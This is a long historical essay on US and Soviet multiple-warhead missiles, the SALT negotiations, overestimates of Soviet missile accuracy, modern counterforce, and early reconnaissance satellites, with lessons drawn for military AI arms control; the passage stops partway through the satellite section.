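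The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 tested the argument that MIRVs were needed to overcome missile defences. It limited each side to two small defensive sites, yet the United States continued to deploy MIRVs. In March 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, told senators that the United States would not deploy them if there were no Soviet defences to overcome, and justified the programme as insurance in case Moscow broke the treaty. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter had testified more frankly in 1969 that MIRVs were a response to scattered targets, not to missile defence. Planners had the idea of putting them on Minuteman missiles in 1962 and 1963, when they wanted a cheap way to cover more targets.

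Cost was a better argument for MIRVs, because they fitted into existing silos and submarines. Robert McNamara, defence secretary until 1968, welcomed them as an alternative to the extra missiles that the air force wanted. Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) quotes an article in which Melvin Laird, defence secretary under President Richard Nixon, gave similar reasons. Soviet factories were producing 200 to 300 new missiles a year, and many members of Congress opposed more military spending. Laird added that MIRVs would leave the United States with more warheads after a Soviet first strike. The table above supports this unless the attacking warheads are very accurate.

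Supporters also expected a lasting American lead. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), signed in May 1972, allowed the Soviet Union more launchers than the United States (1,607 to 1,054 for land-based missiles and 740 to 656 for submarine missiles) but did not limit warheads. In June, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, assured senators that the United States would keep its lead in warheads for the five years of the agreement, even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. He was pleased that the agreement confined the competition to technology, where he thought the Americans had a significant advantage.

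The main opponent inside the government was Gerard Smith, who led both the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the American delegation to SALT. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) traces his campaign through the American archives. In 1969 Smith proposed that both sides "stop where we are" by building no more launchers and banning MIRVs and missile defences. He reasoned that each side already had a secure second-strike capability and neither was seeking a first-strike one. He warned that if an agreement left some weapons unrestricted, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels".

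That June, his agency forecast that the Soviet Union would be able to put eight warheads on its largest missile, the SS-9, by 1978. With 400 such missiles, the Soviets could then aim 3,200 accurate warheads at about 1,000 Minuteman silos. McNamara had given a similar warning in January 1968. In a magazine interview in September 1967, however, he had praised MIRVs and claimed a substantial lead over the Soviet Union, which is hard to reconcile with Kieninger's view that he opposed the MIRV programme.

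### A ban that had to come early

A ban on multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs) would have been practical only for a short time. Satellites and radar could detect flight tests, so each side could have checked that the other was not testing. Once a country had finished its tests, nobody could tell from outside how many warheads a missile in a silo carried. The United States had flown seven MIRV tests of the Minuteman by June 1969, planned 21 more over the next year, and finished in the summer of 1970.

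In June 1969, 45 members of Congress warned that it would be too late to stop MIRVs once testing was complete. The Senate later voted 72 to 6 for a resolution calling for an immediate suspension of new offensive and defensive deployments. Laird briefly agreed that a MIRV ban was in the American interest, and two members of Kissinger's own staff came to support Smith's plan. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, objected that halting tests meant trusting an unpredictable adversary.

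Nixon forbade Smith to offer the plan. In April 1970, to satisfy Congress, the administration proposed a MIRV ban that it expected Moscow to refuse. The proposal would have banned testing and deployment but not production, and would have required inspectors on Soviet soil. By then the Americans had nearly finished testing and the Soviet Union had not begun. Soviet negotiators responded by proposing a ban on production and deployment but not on testing, with no inspectors.

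According to the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, then the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Kissinger joked in private that the Soviets were clever to suggest banning something only the Americans had (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of*, 2009).

It is uncertain whether a sincere offer would have succeeded. Kieninger calls the first months of Nixon's presidency a unique opportunity, but accepts that nobody knows how Moscow would have answered Smith's plan. Krepon and colleagues found little evidence that anyone in the Kremlin seriously debated the risks of MIRVs for arms control. William Hyland, who worked for Kissinger, thought that refusing to ban MIRVs was the key decision of SALT. But he doubted that Nixon could have forced the Pentagon to give up both MIRVs and most missile defences and then persuaded the Soviet Union to agree.

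### The arms race that followed

The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in 1973 and, by Kieninger's account, deployed the first in 1974. The SS-18, the successor to the SS-9, entered service with eight warheads in 1975, three years earlier than the arms control agency had forecast, and a later version carried ten. By about 1978, the SS-18 and a smaller missile, the SS-19, together had almost 500 launchers and more than 3,000 warheads, close to the total the agency had feared.

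Kieninger puts the growth of the Soviet land-based force at about 500 warheads a year. Estimates in Air & Space Forces Magazine imply a faster rate. By those estimates, each side had roughly 2,200 warheads on land-based missiles in 1975. By 1980 the Soviet Union had 5,630, while the American number had not changed.

Kissinger's forecast was correct in a narrow sense. In 1978 the United States had almost 10,000 strategic warheads, about twice as many as in 1970 and still more than the Soviet Union. Most of them were on submarines and bombers. But the United States lost its lead in land-based warheads, which were best suited to a quick attack on silos.

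In March 1973 Kissinger told Alexis Johnson, who had taken over the SALT delegation, that equally good MIRVs on both sides would make it "a first strike world again". At a press briefing in December 1974 he said he regretted not considering "the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully five years earlier. Michael Krepon, who wrote both Arms Control Wonk articles, thinks Kissinger had foreseen them. The evidence favours Krepon, since Kissinger had sent Nixon a memorandum in July 1970 on the danger to American silos once the Soviet Union had MIRVs too. Kissinger misjudged how soon the Soviet Union would catch up, but he knew what would happen when it did.

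The arms race also changed war plans. The list of targets for American nuclear weapons grew from about 10,000 in 1967 to 16,000 in 1971, 25,000 in 1976 and 40,000 by the end of 1978. With more warheads, planners could target minor sites, and the longer list then helped to justify more warheads.

Both governments worried that their silos were vulnerable. The United States spent years looking for a safe way to base the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. Planners considered moving it through hundreds of kilometres of concrete tunnel, shuttling it among desert shelters, and packing silos so closely that the first explosions would destroy the warheads arriving behind them. The air force eventually put 50 in existing silos, which did nothing to make them less vulnerable. The Soviet Union built mobile missiles and, from the mid-1970s, prepared to launch on warning. Arbatov and Dvorkin think it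 might have prepared to do this anyway, because new radars and satellites had made launch on warning possible, but that the American emphasis on counterforce made it more urgent.

Neither side attacked, even when the numbers most favoured a first strike. That supports Kroenig's argument that starting a nuclear war would remain the worst choice open to a leader. But it does not show that making a first strike easier is safe, because both countries also had submarines that could have retaliated after any attack on silos. Geist and Lohn's expectation that threatened states build more weapons and adopt riskier postures fits the record well.

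### Did MIRVs serve anyone?

Arbatov and Dvorkin argue that MIRVs harmed both countries. They say American MIRVs provoked the Soviet Union into building its own, the United States responded with the MX and Trident II, and the Soviet Union responded with more missiles. They blame MIRVs for much of the expense of this competition and for nearly two decades of failed arms control. The second SALT treaty, signed in 1979, capped MIRVed missiles, but critics in the United States objected to the Soviet advantage in large land-based ones, and the Senate never approved it.

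Some of their own evidence suggests that the Soviet programme was more than a reaction. Two Soviet design bureaus competed to build a MIRVed missile, and the leadership meant to choose one but deployed both because each bureau had powerful patrons. Soviet experts preferred the design with four warheads to the one with six, because fewer warheads made a missile a less tempting target, but the leadership wanted as many warheads as possible. An American halt might have slowed the Soviet programme, but would not necessarily have stopped it.

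In another essay in the collection, Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long argue that MIRVs and accurate warheads served real American aims. They reject the common view that the armed services and their allies in Congress forced these weapons on the country. Parts of the air force resisted MIRVs on Minuteman because they preferred large warheads or wanted to spend the money on bombers. Many naval officers saw the MIRVed Poseidon missile as a threat to their shipbuilding budget, but civilian officials pushed both programmes through.

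American officials wanted to deter the Soviet Union and reassure allies, and they thought appearances mattered. Nixon feared that European governments would lose their nerve if America looked weaker. Schlesinger privately said he had "never bought the Minuteman vulnerability argument", but he still wanted better weapons because other people compared the numbers. Some officials also hoped to limit the damage to the United States if war came. About 70 per cent of Soviet strategic warheads were on land-based missiles, against 20 per cent of American ones, so the Soviet Union had more to lose if silos on both sides became vulnerable. In 1976 two State Department officials warned Kissinger that, if the MX missile was in service, an American first strike in the mid-1980s could destroy nearly 90 per cent of Soviet strategic warheads.

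Green and Long rely on minutes and memoranda, which are good evidence of what officials wanted but weaker evidence that the weapons achieved it, since nobody knows whether the allies would have distanced themselves from the United States without them. The two essays also conflict less than they seem to. An ability to destroy most Soviet warheads would have helped the United States limit damage, and it would also have given Soviet leaders good reason to launch on warning. The bargaining-chip argument for MIRVs clearly failed. Officials had said American weapons could be traded for Soviet limits, but Green and Long conclude that the United States traded nothing away.

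### The return of MIRVs

In January 1993 the United States and Russia signed START II, a treaty that banned MIRVs on land-based missiles but allowed them on submarines. Many Russians thought it unfair, because Russia relied on land-based missiles and the United States had the stronger submarine force. The Russian parliament delayed approval for seven years, and the treaty never took effect. The United States removed MIRVs from its land-based missiles anyway. It retired the last MX missile in 2005, decided in 2010 to leave one warhead on each Minuteman III, and finished removing the others in 2014. Russia kept its MIRVs and developed the Sarmat to replace the SS-18.

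China showed a missile with several warheads, the DF-5B, at a parade in September 2015. Jeffrey Lewis, an American specialist on China's nuclear forces, writes in the same collection that China could have deployed such a missile almost two decades earlier. He thinks China wanted to match the technology of other powers and to get past American missile defences. Other contributors predicted that India would follow China, and Pakistan would follow India. But Pakistan moved first, testing the Ababeel, a missile designed to carry several warheads past Indian defences, in January 2017. India tested its Agni-5 with MIRVs in March 2024.

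Krepon expected the three countries to add perhaps 200 warheads in this way over 10 to 15 years, and saw little sign that China or India wanted to target enemy missiles. He now seems to have underestimated China. Satellite photographs revealed about 300 new Chinese silos in 2021, and the US Defense Department put the Chinese stockpile at more than 600 warheads in 2024. MIRVs account for only part of that growth. But MIRVed missiles in those silos would recreate the Cold War problem, because an attacker would know where they were. They are safer on mobile launchers, as long as nobody can track the launchers.

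New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads, expired in February 2026. It had allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. The United States can now put up to three warheads on each Minuteman III again, or load more onto its submarine missiles. In 2023, a congressional commission on nuclear strategy recommended that the United States prepare to do so, since it faces both Russia and a growing Chinese force.

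Whether extra warheads are placed on land or at sea matters more than the total number. The United States keeps about 400 Minuteman missiles in service, each with one warhead. An attacker who aimed two warheads at each missile would use 800 to destroy at most 400. If each missile carried three warheads, the same 800 could destroy 1,200. Extra warheads on submarines at sea would not give an attacker this advantage, although Russia and China might still see them as a threat to their silos.

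### Would a leader in AI make the same mistake?

The history of MIRVs suggests that a country ahead in AI may overrate its lead and miss the best moment to agree on limits. Kissinger and Allison (2023) argue in *The Path to AI Arms Control* that restraints must come "before AI is built into the security structure of each society", and that AI spreads too fast for the decades of negotiation that nuclear arms control took. They thought the United States and China, as the only two AI superpowers, had little time to agree on guidelines, and they urged Presidents Biden and Xi to hold a summit on the subject.

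Kissinger and Allison do not mention MIRVs, although Kissinger made the decisions of 1969 and 1970. They cite SALT for limiting launchers but omit that it allowed warheads to multiply. The case would have supported their point about timing and shown that an agreement can move an arms race elsewhere, as Smith warned.

The comparison between MIRVs and AI holds up well when it comes to a head start. The United States tested MIRVs about five years before the Soviet Union and deployed them about four years before. It gained little from this lead, even though the Soviet Union had to design new missiles, miniature warheads and computers. Software is easier to copy, so a lead in a military use of AI could be even shorter, unless it depends on scarce chips or on data that a rival cannot collect.

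The comparison with AI is weaker on when to set limits. Negotiators in 1969 knew what they had to stop and roughly when it would be too late, because flight tests were visible and a missile needed a certain number of them. A military can train and improve an algorithm without any such public event, and there may be little to count under an AI agreement, so governments could miss the time to set limits without realizing it.

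Officials went ahead with MIRVs despite accurate warnings, because they feared Soviet missile production more than a future with MIRVs on both sides. Better forecasts of the dangers of AI may therefore change little if each government fears falling behind more than it fears those dangers. The Americans could also have traded away MIRV tests. In November 1969 Smith argued that halting them was the only concession that might persuade Moscow to stop building missiles. By 1974 Soviet MIRVs were on the way, and offering a halt would no longer have gained the Americans anything.

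A country that is behind has its own reason to refuse a freeze. The Soviet Union rejected an American proposal in 1964 because the freeze would have kept the Soviets behind, and Moscow could not accept a ban on MIRV tests once the Americans had almost finished theirs. China could object to a freeze on military AI for the same reason. To get an agreement, the leading country would probably have to give up part of its advantage while it still had one, which Nixon refused to do.

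SALT did produce strict limits on missile defences, which were expensive, probably would not have worked well, and had only lukewarm support in the Pentagon. MIRVs were cheap and effective, and the Pentagon defended them passionately. If AI follows this pattern, governments will find it easiest to renounce uses that their armed forces do not want, such as giving a machine authority to launch. The pledges of human control made since 2022 are of this kind, and none of them restricts AI that searches for submarines or mobile launchers, which armed forces do want.

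## Missile accuracy and the Soviet first strike that was feared

A MIRVed missile threatens silos only if its warheads land close to them. A silo is a narrow concrete shaft with a heavy lid, and the missile inside may survive an explosion half a kilometre away. In the late 1970s many American officials and strategists came to believe that new Soviet warheads were accurate enough to destroy nearly all American land-based missiles. Soviet documents that reached an American archive after the Cold War show that the warheads were not that accurate.

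### How close a warhead has to land

A ballistic missile steers only while its engines burn, which takes a few minutes of a flight lasting about half an hour. Its guidance is inertial, meaning it relies on onboard instruments and needs no outside signal that an enemy could jam. Gyroscopes hold a small platform steady while the missile turns around it. Accelerometers on the platform measure changes in speed, and a computer adds these up to work out the missile's position and speed. Once both are right for the target, the missile releases the warhead. A small error at release grows during the fall, so if the speed is wrong by one metre per second, the warhead lands more than a kilometre from its target.

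Engineers measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half of the warheads fall. An attacker also needs to know the lethal radius (LR), the greatest distance at which the explosion still destroys the silo. It depends on the warhead's yield, or explosive power, and on how much pressure the silo can withstand. The chance that one warhead destroys one silo is

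1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

If the lethal radius equals the CEP, a warhead has a 50 per cent chance of destroying its target, because half of the warheads fall within that radius. If the lethal radius is twice the CEP, the chance rises to 94 per cent.

Suppose the lethal radius is 300 metres, the attacker aims two warheads at each of 1,000 silos, and every missile works:

| CEP | Chance that one warhead destroys the silo | Chance with two warheads | Silos that survive |
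|---|---|---|---|
| 700 m | 12% | 22% | 775 |
| 400 m | 32% | 54% | 459 |
| 250 m | 63% | 86% | 136 |
| 100 m | 99.8% | almost 100% | 0 |

An intelligence analyst who thinks the CEP is 250 metres when it is really 400 will expect 136 missiles to survive instead of 459. A gap remains even if 15 per cent of the warheads fail to arrive, since two warheads per silo would then destroy 79 per cent of the silos at 250 metres and 47 per cent at 400.

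Accuracy matters more than yield because the lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the yield. Halving the CEP has the same effect as doubling the lethal radius, which would take a warhead eight times as powerful. Reducing the CEP from 400 metres to 250 is equivalent to increasing the yield about fourfold.

### The window of vulnerability

When the Soviet Union began to deploy MIRVs in 1974, American intelligence agencies agreed that the warheads' CEP was no better than about 470 metres. The agencies thought that the next generation, due in the early 1980s, might reach 280 metres, so they expected no serious threat to American silos until the middle or late 1980s. Some outsiders were already more worried. Lambeth (1975), in *The Evolving Soviet Strategic Threat*, wrote that the Soviet Union appeared close to being able to disarm the Minuteman force in a first strike.

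The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent outsiders, also thought that the agencies were underestimating Soviet progress. In August 1975 its chairman proposed that a rival team examine the same secret data. William Colby, then director of Central Intelligence, put the idea off, but his successor, George Bush, accepted it in 1976. The rival team, known as Team B, had two panels on technical questions and a third on Soviet aims. In the introduction to Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the third panel described its task as finding out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the official estimates held.

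That framing invited a one-sided answer, and the panel's members already leaned one way. In 1978 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability and Objectives* praised the technical panels but concluded that the choice of members for the third panel had determined its outcome in advance. The committee also criticised the agencies for sending fairly junior analysts to debate well-known and articulate opponents. It did not try to judge whose estimates were right.

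Team B had less direct effect on US estimates of Soviet missile accuracy than its reputation suggests. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) traces how these estimates changed. After 1976, US intelligence agencies generally put the CEP of the first Soviet MIRVs at about 400 metres instead of 470, which was too small a revision to change the estimated threat much. Then, in October 1977, the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of its three MIRVed missiles. American analysts apparently mistook these for the next generation of missiles, which they had expected several years later, and estimated their CEP at 220 to 280 metres. This was roughly the accuracy they had forecast for the 1980s.

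In an estimate for 1978, American intelligence agencies projected that ten years later no more than about 17 of 1,000 American silos would survive a Soviet attack with two warheads on each. A common claim in the public debate was that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90 per cent of American land-based missiles with as few as 210 of its own 1,400. If each Soviet missile carried ten warheads, 210 missiles would provide about two for each of the 1,054 American silos. In 1981 the agencies reported that a well-executed attack could already destroy 75 to 80 per cent of the Minuteman silos.

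After a Soviet first strike, the United States would still have had its submarines and bombers, which American intelligence estimated could destroy more than 70 per cent of the Soviet economy by value. Those who feared a first strike replied that a president might not dare to use them. Submarine missiles were not accurate enough to hit Soviet silos, so the president could retaliate promptly only against cities, and the Soviet Union would have enough missiles left to destroy American cities in return. On this reasoning, Moscow would not need to attack. It could take more risks in a crisis, knowing that Washington had made the same calculation. They expected the danger to last until new American missiles arrived in the mid to late 1980s. This period was called the "window of vulnerability", and Kissinger spoke of five to seven perilous years.

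The strategist Colin Gray, who favoured the MX missile, was sceptical of the "window of vulnerability". In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Vulnerabilities* (1981), he called it an exclusively Western thesis that no Soviet authority supported. He pointed out that Soviet planners had to consider that the Americans might launch their missiles before the Soviet warheads arrived, and that Soviet leaders feared a military defeat would break up their empire. Gambling on a brief advantage would have been what the Soviets called adventurism, which he described as a cardinal Soviet sin.

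### What the Soviet documents show

Vitalii Kataev advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990 and kept copies of official papers and notes on missile programmes, now held at the Hoover Institution. Podvig found in them the results of the flight tests that had caused so much alarm. The improved SS-17 had a CEP of about 400 metres, and the improved SS-18 and SS-19 performed similarly. Soviet planners put the accuracy of all three missiles at 350 to 400 metres.

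The papers also give a CEP of 650 to 700 metres for the first Soviet MIRVs. The American estimate of 470 metres in 1974 therefore overstated their accuracy, and the revision after Team B overstated it further. The Soviet Union did not decide to develop silo-based missiles with a CEP of 220 metres until 1983, and first deployed them in 1987 and 1988. Podvig calculates that in 1991 Soviet missiles had barely reached the ability to destroy silos that American intelligence had attributed to them a decade earlier.

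Podvig's simple model assumes that 85 per cent of Soviet missiles work and that no incoming warhead destroys another. With the American figures for accuracy and yield, it reproduces the American results, so the disagreement comes from those figures, not the method. The Soviet test range was about 6,300 kilometres long, but missiles aimed at American silos would have had to fly 8,000 to 9,000, so they would probably have been less accurate in war than in tests. In 1985 American intelligence also concluded that the SS-19 was less accurate than it had thought, and raised its estimate of the missile's CEP from about 220 metres to about 390.

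The Americans also overrated Soviet silos. They thought some could withstand 5,000 pounds per square inch (psi) of blast pressure, or even 15,000 to 25,000. According to Kataev's papers, the strongest silos in 1985 could withstand 1,500 psi, and about 40 per cent could withstand 150 or less. In 1978 American analysts thought that about 650 Soviet land-based missiles could survive an American first strike, but Podvig puts the number for 1979 at about 300. Together, the two mistakes made the Soviet Union look able to disarm its enemy and survive the retaliation.

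Soviet intentions are harder to establish than the accuracy of Soviet missiles. Podvig argues that a government seeking a first strike would have given accuracy a higher priority. Soviet engineers tested a warhead that could steer itself by radar at the end of its flight, but the government shelved it in 1980 and never deployed a later version. The government's heavy spending on mobile missiles, radiation-resistant electronics, and guidance that would let a missile leave its silo about three minutes after an attack suggests that it was preparing to retaliate.

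In the early 1990s, the contractor BDM interviewed retired Soviet officers and officials for the Pentagon. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, report that nearly all of them had thought the United States was preparing for a first strike. Soviet analysts saw in satellite photographs that American missile silos stood close together under fairly thin cover. They concluded that the United States must plan to use such exposed missiles in a first strike rather than to retaliate. American analysts made a similar mistake when they inferred from the number of Soviet warheads that the Soviet Union planned to win a nuclear war.

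Interviewees' memories can be self-serving, and some of what they described is not reassuring. Soviet leaders kept the option of a pre-emptive strike if they saw an attack coming, until General Secretary Leonid Brezhnev renounced it in 1980. The BDM analysts warned that American officials had played down this possibility and might have provoked such a strike in a crisis. The evidence that the Soviet Union could not disarm the United States is therefore stronger than the evidence that it never considered striking first.

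The error also fitted a habit that Raymond Garthoff, who worked on Soviet estimates at the CIA, describes in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. American analysts leaned towards the worst plausible case because they thought an underestimate might bring disaster, while an overestimate would only lead to too much spending on defence. In the mid-1950s they projected 700 to 800 Soviet heavy bombers, but the Soviet Union never had more than about 150. Garthoff objects that analysts treated the Soviet threat as fixed, when Soviet leaders were partly responding to American weapons. An overestimate could therefore lead the United States to build more weapons and the Soviet Union to build more in response.

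### What the estimate led to, and how the scare ended

Podvig writes that fear of a Soviet first strike produced much of the political support for the MX, the Trident II submarine missile and, later, President Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence plan. The fear also gave critics of the second SALT treaty one of their main arguments. Basing the MX was projected to cost as much as 20 billion dollars, according to a U.S. Senate hearing on the 1981 budget. But a correct estimate of Soviet missile accuracy might not have stopped these programmes, because officials also wanted accurate missiles to reassure allies and limit damage in a war. Gray thought the MX would eventually threaten Soviet forces more than Soviet missiles threatened American ones, because the Soviet Union kept more of its weapons in silos.

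In January 1983, with no agreement on where to put the MX, Reagan appointed a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired air force general. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983) reported in April that the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all of the 1,047 American silos with only part of its force. It did not correct the accuracy estimate, but it argued against judging the silos apart from the bombers and submarines.

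The commission argued that a large American force would escape a Soviet first strike, however the Soviet Union timed it. Soviet missiles launched from submarines near the American coast could reach bomber bases quickly, while missiles from Soviet territory took much longer to reach the silos. If the Soviet Union launched both at once, the United States would have more than a quarter of an hour after the explosions at the bomber bases to fire its land-based missiles. If it delayed the submarine missiles so that everything landed together, the bombers on alert would take off as soon as American sensors detected the first launches. American submarines at sea would be untouched in either case.

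The commission nevertheless recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos. It argued that cancelling the missile would suggest a lack of national will and give Moscow less reason to negotiate. For the longer term it wanted a small missile with one warhead, which would make each silo or launcher a less valuable target. A critic in The New Leader's *The Politics of Saving the MX* called the findings "a recipe for acquiring the MX, nothing more". Putting the country's most valuable land-based missiles in existing silos made little sense if those silos were really in such danger. Still, the report largely ended the public scare two years before American intelligence corrected its figure for the SS-19.

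### American missiles become accurate

The commission predicted that accuracy would keep improving and that silos might not offer reasonable protection beyond the end of the century. It was right, although accuracy improved most on American submarines. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a summary of their 2017 article "The New Era of Counterforce", the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance in 2017. They attribute the change to better missile guidance and more exact measurement of the submarines' own positions. If failures are ignored, the formula above implies that the CEP shrank to about a fifth of its former size relative to the lethal radius.

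Lieber and Press argue that such accuracy also makes fratricide much less of a concern for an attacker. Fratricide occurs when the explosion of one warhead destroys the next one as it arrives. If a warhead can fail but hardly ever misses, the attacker needs a second one only when the first has not exploded. Accurate warheads can also be smaller and explode high enough to avoid most fallout, so a first strike on silos might kill far fewer civilians. That could make a first strike more tempting in a crisis.

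A new fuze for US submarine warheads made them more likely to destroy missile silos without making the missiles more accurate (Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol, 2017, *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability*). A nuclear explosion can destroy a silo from anywhere within a dome-shaped space above it. The older fuze detonated the warhead at a fixed height, so a warhead on a slightly long path passed through the dome and exploded beyond it. The new fuze measures the warhead's altitude while it is still 60 to 80 kilometres up. If the warhead is higher than it should be, it will land long, so the fuze detonates it earlier, inside the dome. Planners aim slightly beyond the silo so that more warheads pass over it.

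Kristensen and colleagues calculate that the new fuze gives a 100-kiloton warhead an 86 per cent chance of destroying a silo built to withstand 10,000 psi. With the old fuze, the lethal radius against such a silo was about equal to the CEP, so the chance was about half, and an attacker would have needed three warheads to do as well. The navy received the first warheads with the new fuze in 2009. By 2017 it had 506 at sea, and aiming two at each of Russia's 136 silos would have taken 272.

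These figures depend on how strong the silos are. The US military assumes that the hardest Russian silos can withstand 10,000 psi, but the strongest in Kataev's papers could withstand 1,500, and Podvig found no sign that later plans to reinforce the rest went ahead. Against a silo that can withstand 2,000 psi, Kristensen and colleagues' figures suggest that the fuze raises the chance of destroying it from about 83 per cent to 99. If Russian silos are no stronger than the papers indicate, the Trident II's accuracy already put them in serious danger, and the new fuze added less than the best-known figure for it implies.

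Destroying the silos would not disarm Russia either. Kristensen and colleagues themselves think Russia could realistically have 400 to 500 warheads on submarines at sea. The fuze also had a less threatening purpose. A 1994 study by the US Defense and Energy departments found that it would let the navy cover its targets with fewer warheads. Russian planners could hardly rely on that being the motive, though, since the fuze would be just as useful in a first strike.

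Besides their argument about silos, Lieber and Press think that better sensors are exposing submarines and mobile launchers, and their critics concentrate on this claim. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, accepts their account of accuracy but notes that they had to rely on Cold War evidence about submarines because current evidence is secret. Their detailed study of mobile launchers covers North Korea, and they concede in a footnote that its results do not apply directly to countries as large as Russia and China. Ludvik also points out that powerful states have several times considered attacking the arsenals of small nuclear powers but have never done so. According to NIDS's *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, optimists in this debate reply that even a vulnerable arsenal deters, since few leaders would accept a small chance of losing cities.

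The critics have the stronger argument about whether a great power could be disarmed today, but Lieber and Press are right about silos. A state that relies on silos has good reason to consider other ways to protect its missiles. The Soviet Union had already begun to do so. In 1988 the CIA expected mobile launchers, submarines and other moving platforms to make up well over half of Soviet intercontinental forces by the late 1990s.

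### Was better accuracy inevitable?

The Scowcroft Commission described missile accuracy as a trend to which governments had to adapt. In *Inventing Accuracy*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie disputes this. He follows strategic missile guidance through several generations and finds that engineers, armed services and politicians wanted particular things and had to persuade others to pay for them. The engineer Charles Stark Draper, for instance, promoted gyroscopes, built systems that used them, and convinced his customers that they needed what he could make. In a passage that Beauman (2020) reproduces, MacKenzie compares nuclear politics with office politics, which outsiders find "intricate, devious, and boring".

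The Soviet record supports MacKenzie. Soviet engineers had a guided warhead in flight tests in 1978, but their government decided it did not need one. The American fuze had a similar history. The navy ordered the original version for a larger warhead in the early 1980s. The START II treaty was later due to retire the MX, the air force's best weapon against silos, and partly for that reason the navy extended the fuze to its most common warhead in the 1990s, which created a new threat to Russian silos.

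But these were choices about when and where to use accuracy, and over forty years the United States kept choosing more of it. Lieber and Press doubt that restraint would achieve much now, because ordinary wars also require good sensors and precise weapons, and a country that has them already has much of what it needs for nuclear counterforce. This objection is stronger for AI than it was for missile guidance, because hardly anyone outside the armed forces needed a gyroscope good enough for an intercontinental missile, whereas image recognition and data analysis have many civilian buyers. Governments can still decide whether to connect such tools to nuclear targeting. In *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* (2023), Lieber and Press proposed that the United States reconsider its ban on deliberately targeting civilians, which might spare it a new arms competition.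 Many people would find that remedy worse than the problem, but it illustrates how much the demand for accuracy depends on the targets a government selects.

### Estimating an enemy's AI

In their argument about counterforce, Lieber and Press list AI among the technologies that increase the effect of better accuracy and sensors. Kristensen and colleagues quote a description of the 1980s submarine fuze as an early use of "artificial intelligence in a weapon". The fuze used a radar and a calculation, which would not count as AI by current standards. An enemy who reads that a new weapon uses AI therefore learns very little about what it can do.

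Missile accuracy was comparatively easy to estimate. American radar stations near the Soviet border had tracked missile tests since the 1950s, and analysts knew roughly what a guidance system could achieve. They still overestimated the accuracy of the missiles of the late 1970s, putting the CEP about 100 metres too low, and in some estimates nearly 200. An AI system for finding mobile launchers needs no flight tests, so foreign analysts would have to judge it from budgets, published research and the number of sensors. If they reason as Garthoff's colleagues did, they will assume that the system works.

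Small errors in such an estimate could matter a great deal. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has the same independent chance of finding and destroying each one. If it is 95 per cent, five launchers survive on average, and the attacker has less than a 1 per cent chance of destroying them all. If it is 99 per cent, that chance rises to 37 per cent. A government that cannot tell which figure is right does not know whether it has a second-strike capability, and it may prepare for the worse case.

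It is much less certain that Russia and China overrate American AI in this way today. Geist and Lohn described alarm in both countries about American tracking of mobile launchers, and Kristensen and colleagues predicted that Russian planners would "almost surely" see the new fuze as a step towards a pre-emptive strike. Both are American accounts of what foreign governments fear. Russian and Chinese intelligence estimates of AI-aided counterforce are secret, as American estimates of Soviet accuracy were for many years. Public warnings would be weak evidence of what those estimates contain, because a government can exaggerate a threat to win support for its own weapons.

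China's new silos and Russia's new delivery systems are not enough to show that the two governments expect better American counterforce. China might build silos because it wants a larger role in the world, and Russia might build delivery systems because its design bureaus have powerful patrons. In the 1970s, American analysts took a Soviet build-up as evidence of a plan for a first strike. By Podvig's account, the build-up owed more to the inertia of the arms industry. Analysts who now take China's silos as evidence that it fears AI may be making the same kind of mistake.

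If Moscow or Beijing overrates American AI, having several kinds of nuclear force may reassure it even if it never corrects its estimate. The scare of the early 1980s faded after the Scowcroft Commission pointed out that no single attack could destroy silos, bombers and submarines together, which was true even if the estimate of Soviet accuracy was right. Russia, which has all three kinds of force, can reason the same way, and China increasingly can. North Korea depends mainly on mobile launchers in a small country, so it has far fewer other forces to rely on if it comes to believe that an algorithm can find them.

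## Reconnaissance satellites, for verification and for targeting

In the late 1950s, American analysts tried to estimate the size of the Soviet missile force without having found any of its launch sites. Reconnaissance satellites began to fill this gap in August 1960. Their supporters expected good pictures to calm both sides, but Soviet officials thought the pictures would show the United States what to bomb.

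### Open Skies and the Soviet reply

In the 1950s, Americans still remembered Pearl Harbor and feared that the next surprise attack might come with hydrogen bombs. *Starting to Crack a Hard Target* (David, 2020) reports that American intelligence missed practically every important Soviet breakthrough of the time, including the first tests of an intercontinental missile.

At a summit in Geneva in July 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them. Neither side could then have prepared a large attack unnoticed. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev called this "Open Skies" plan espionage, and Soviet officials argued that aerial photographs would help an attacker choose targets.

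The Soviet objection was partly propaganda, but it had a sound military basis. The Soviet Union had few weapons that could reach the United States. As long as the Americans did not know how few or where they were, they could not be confident of destroying them. The United States had less to lose from exchanging such information because it was an open country whose bases were easy to find.

From 1956, the United States photographed parts of the Soviet Union without permission, using the U-2, a spy plane that flew above the reach of Soviet fighters. The flights continued until a Soviet missile shot down a U-2 in May 1960.

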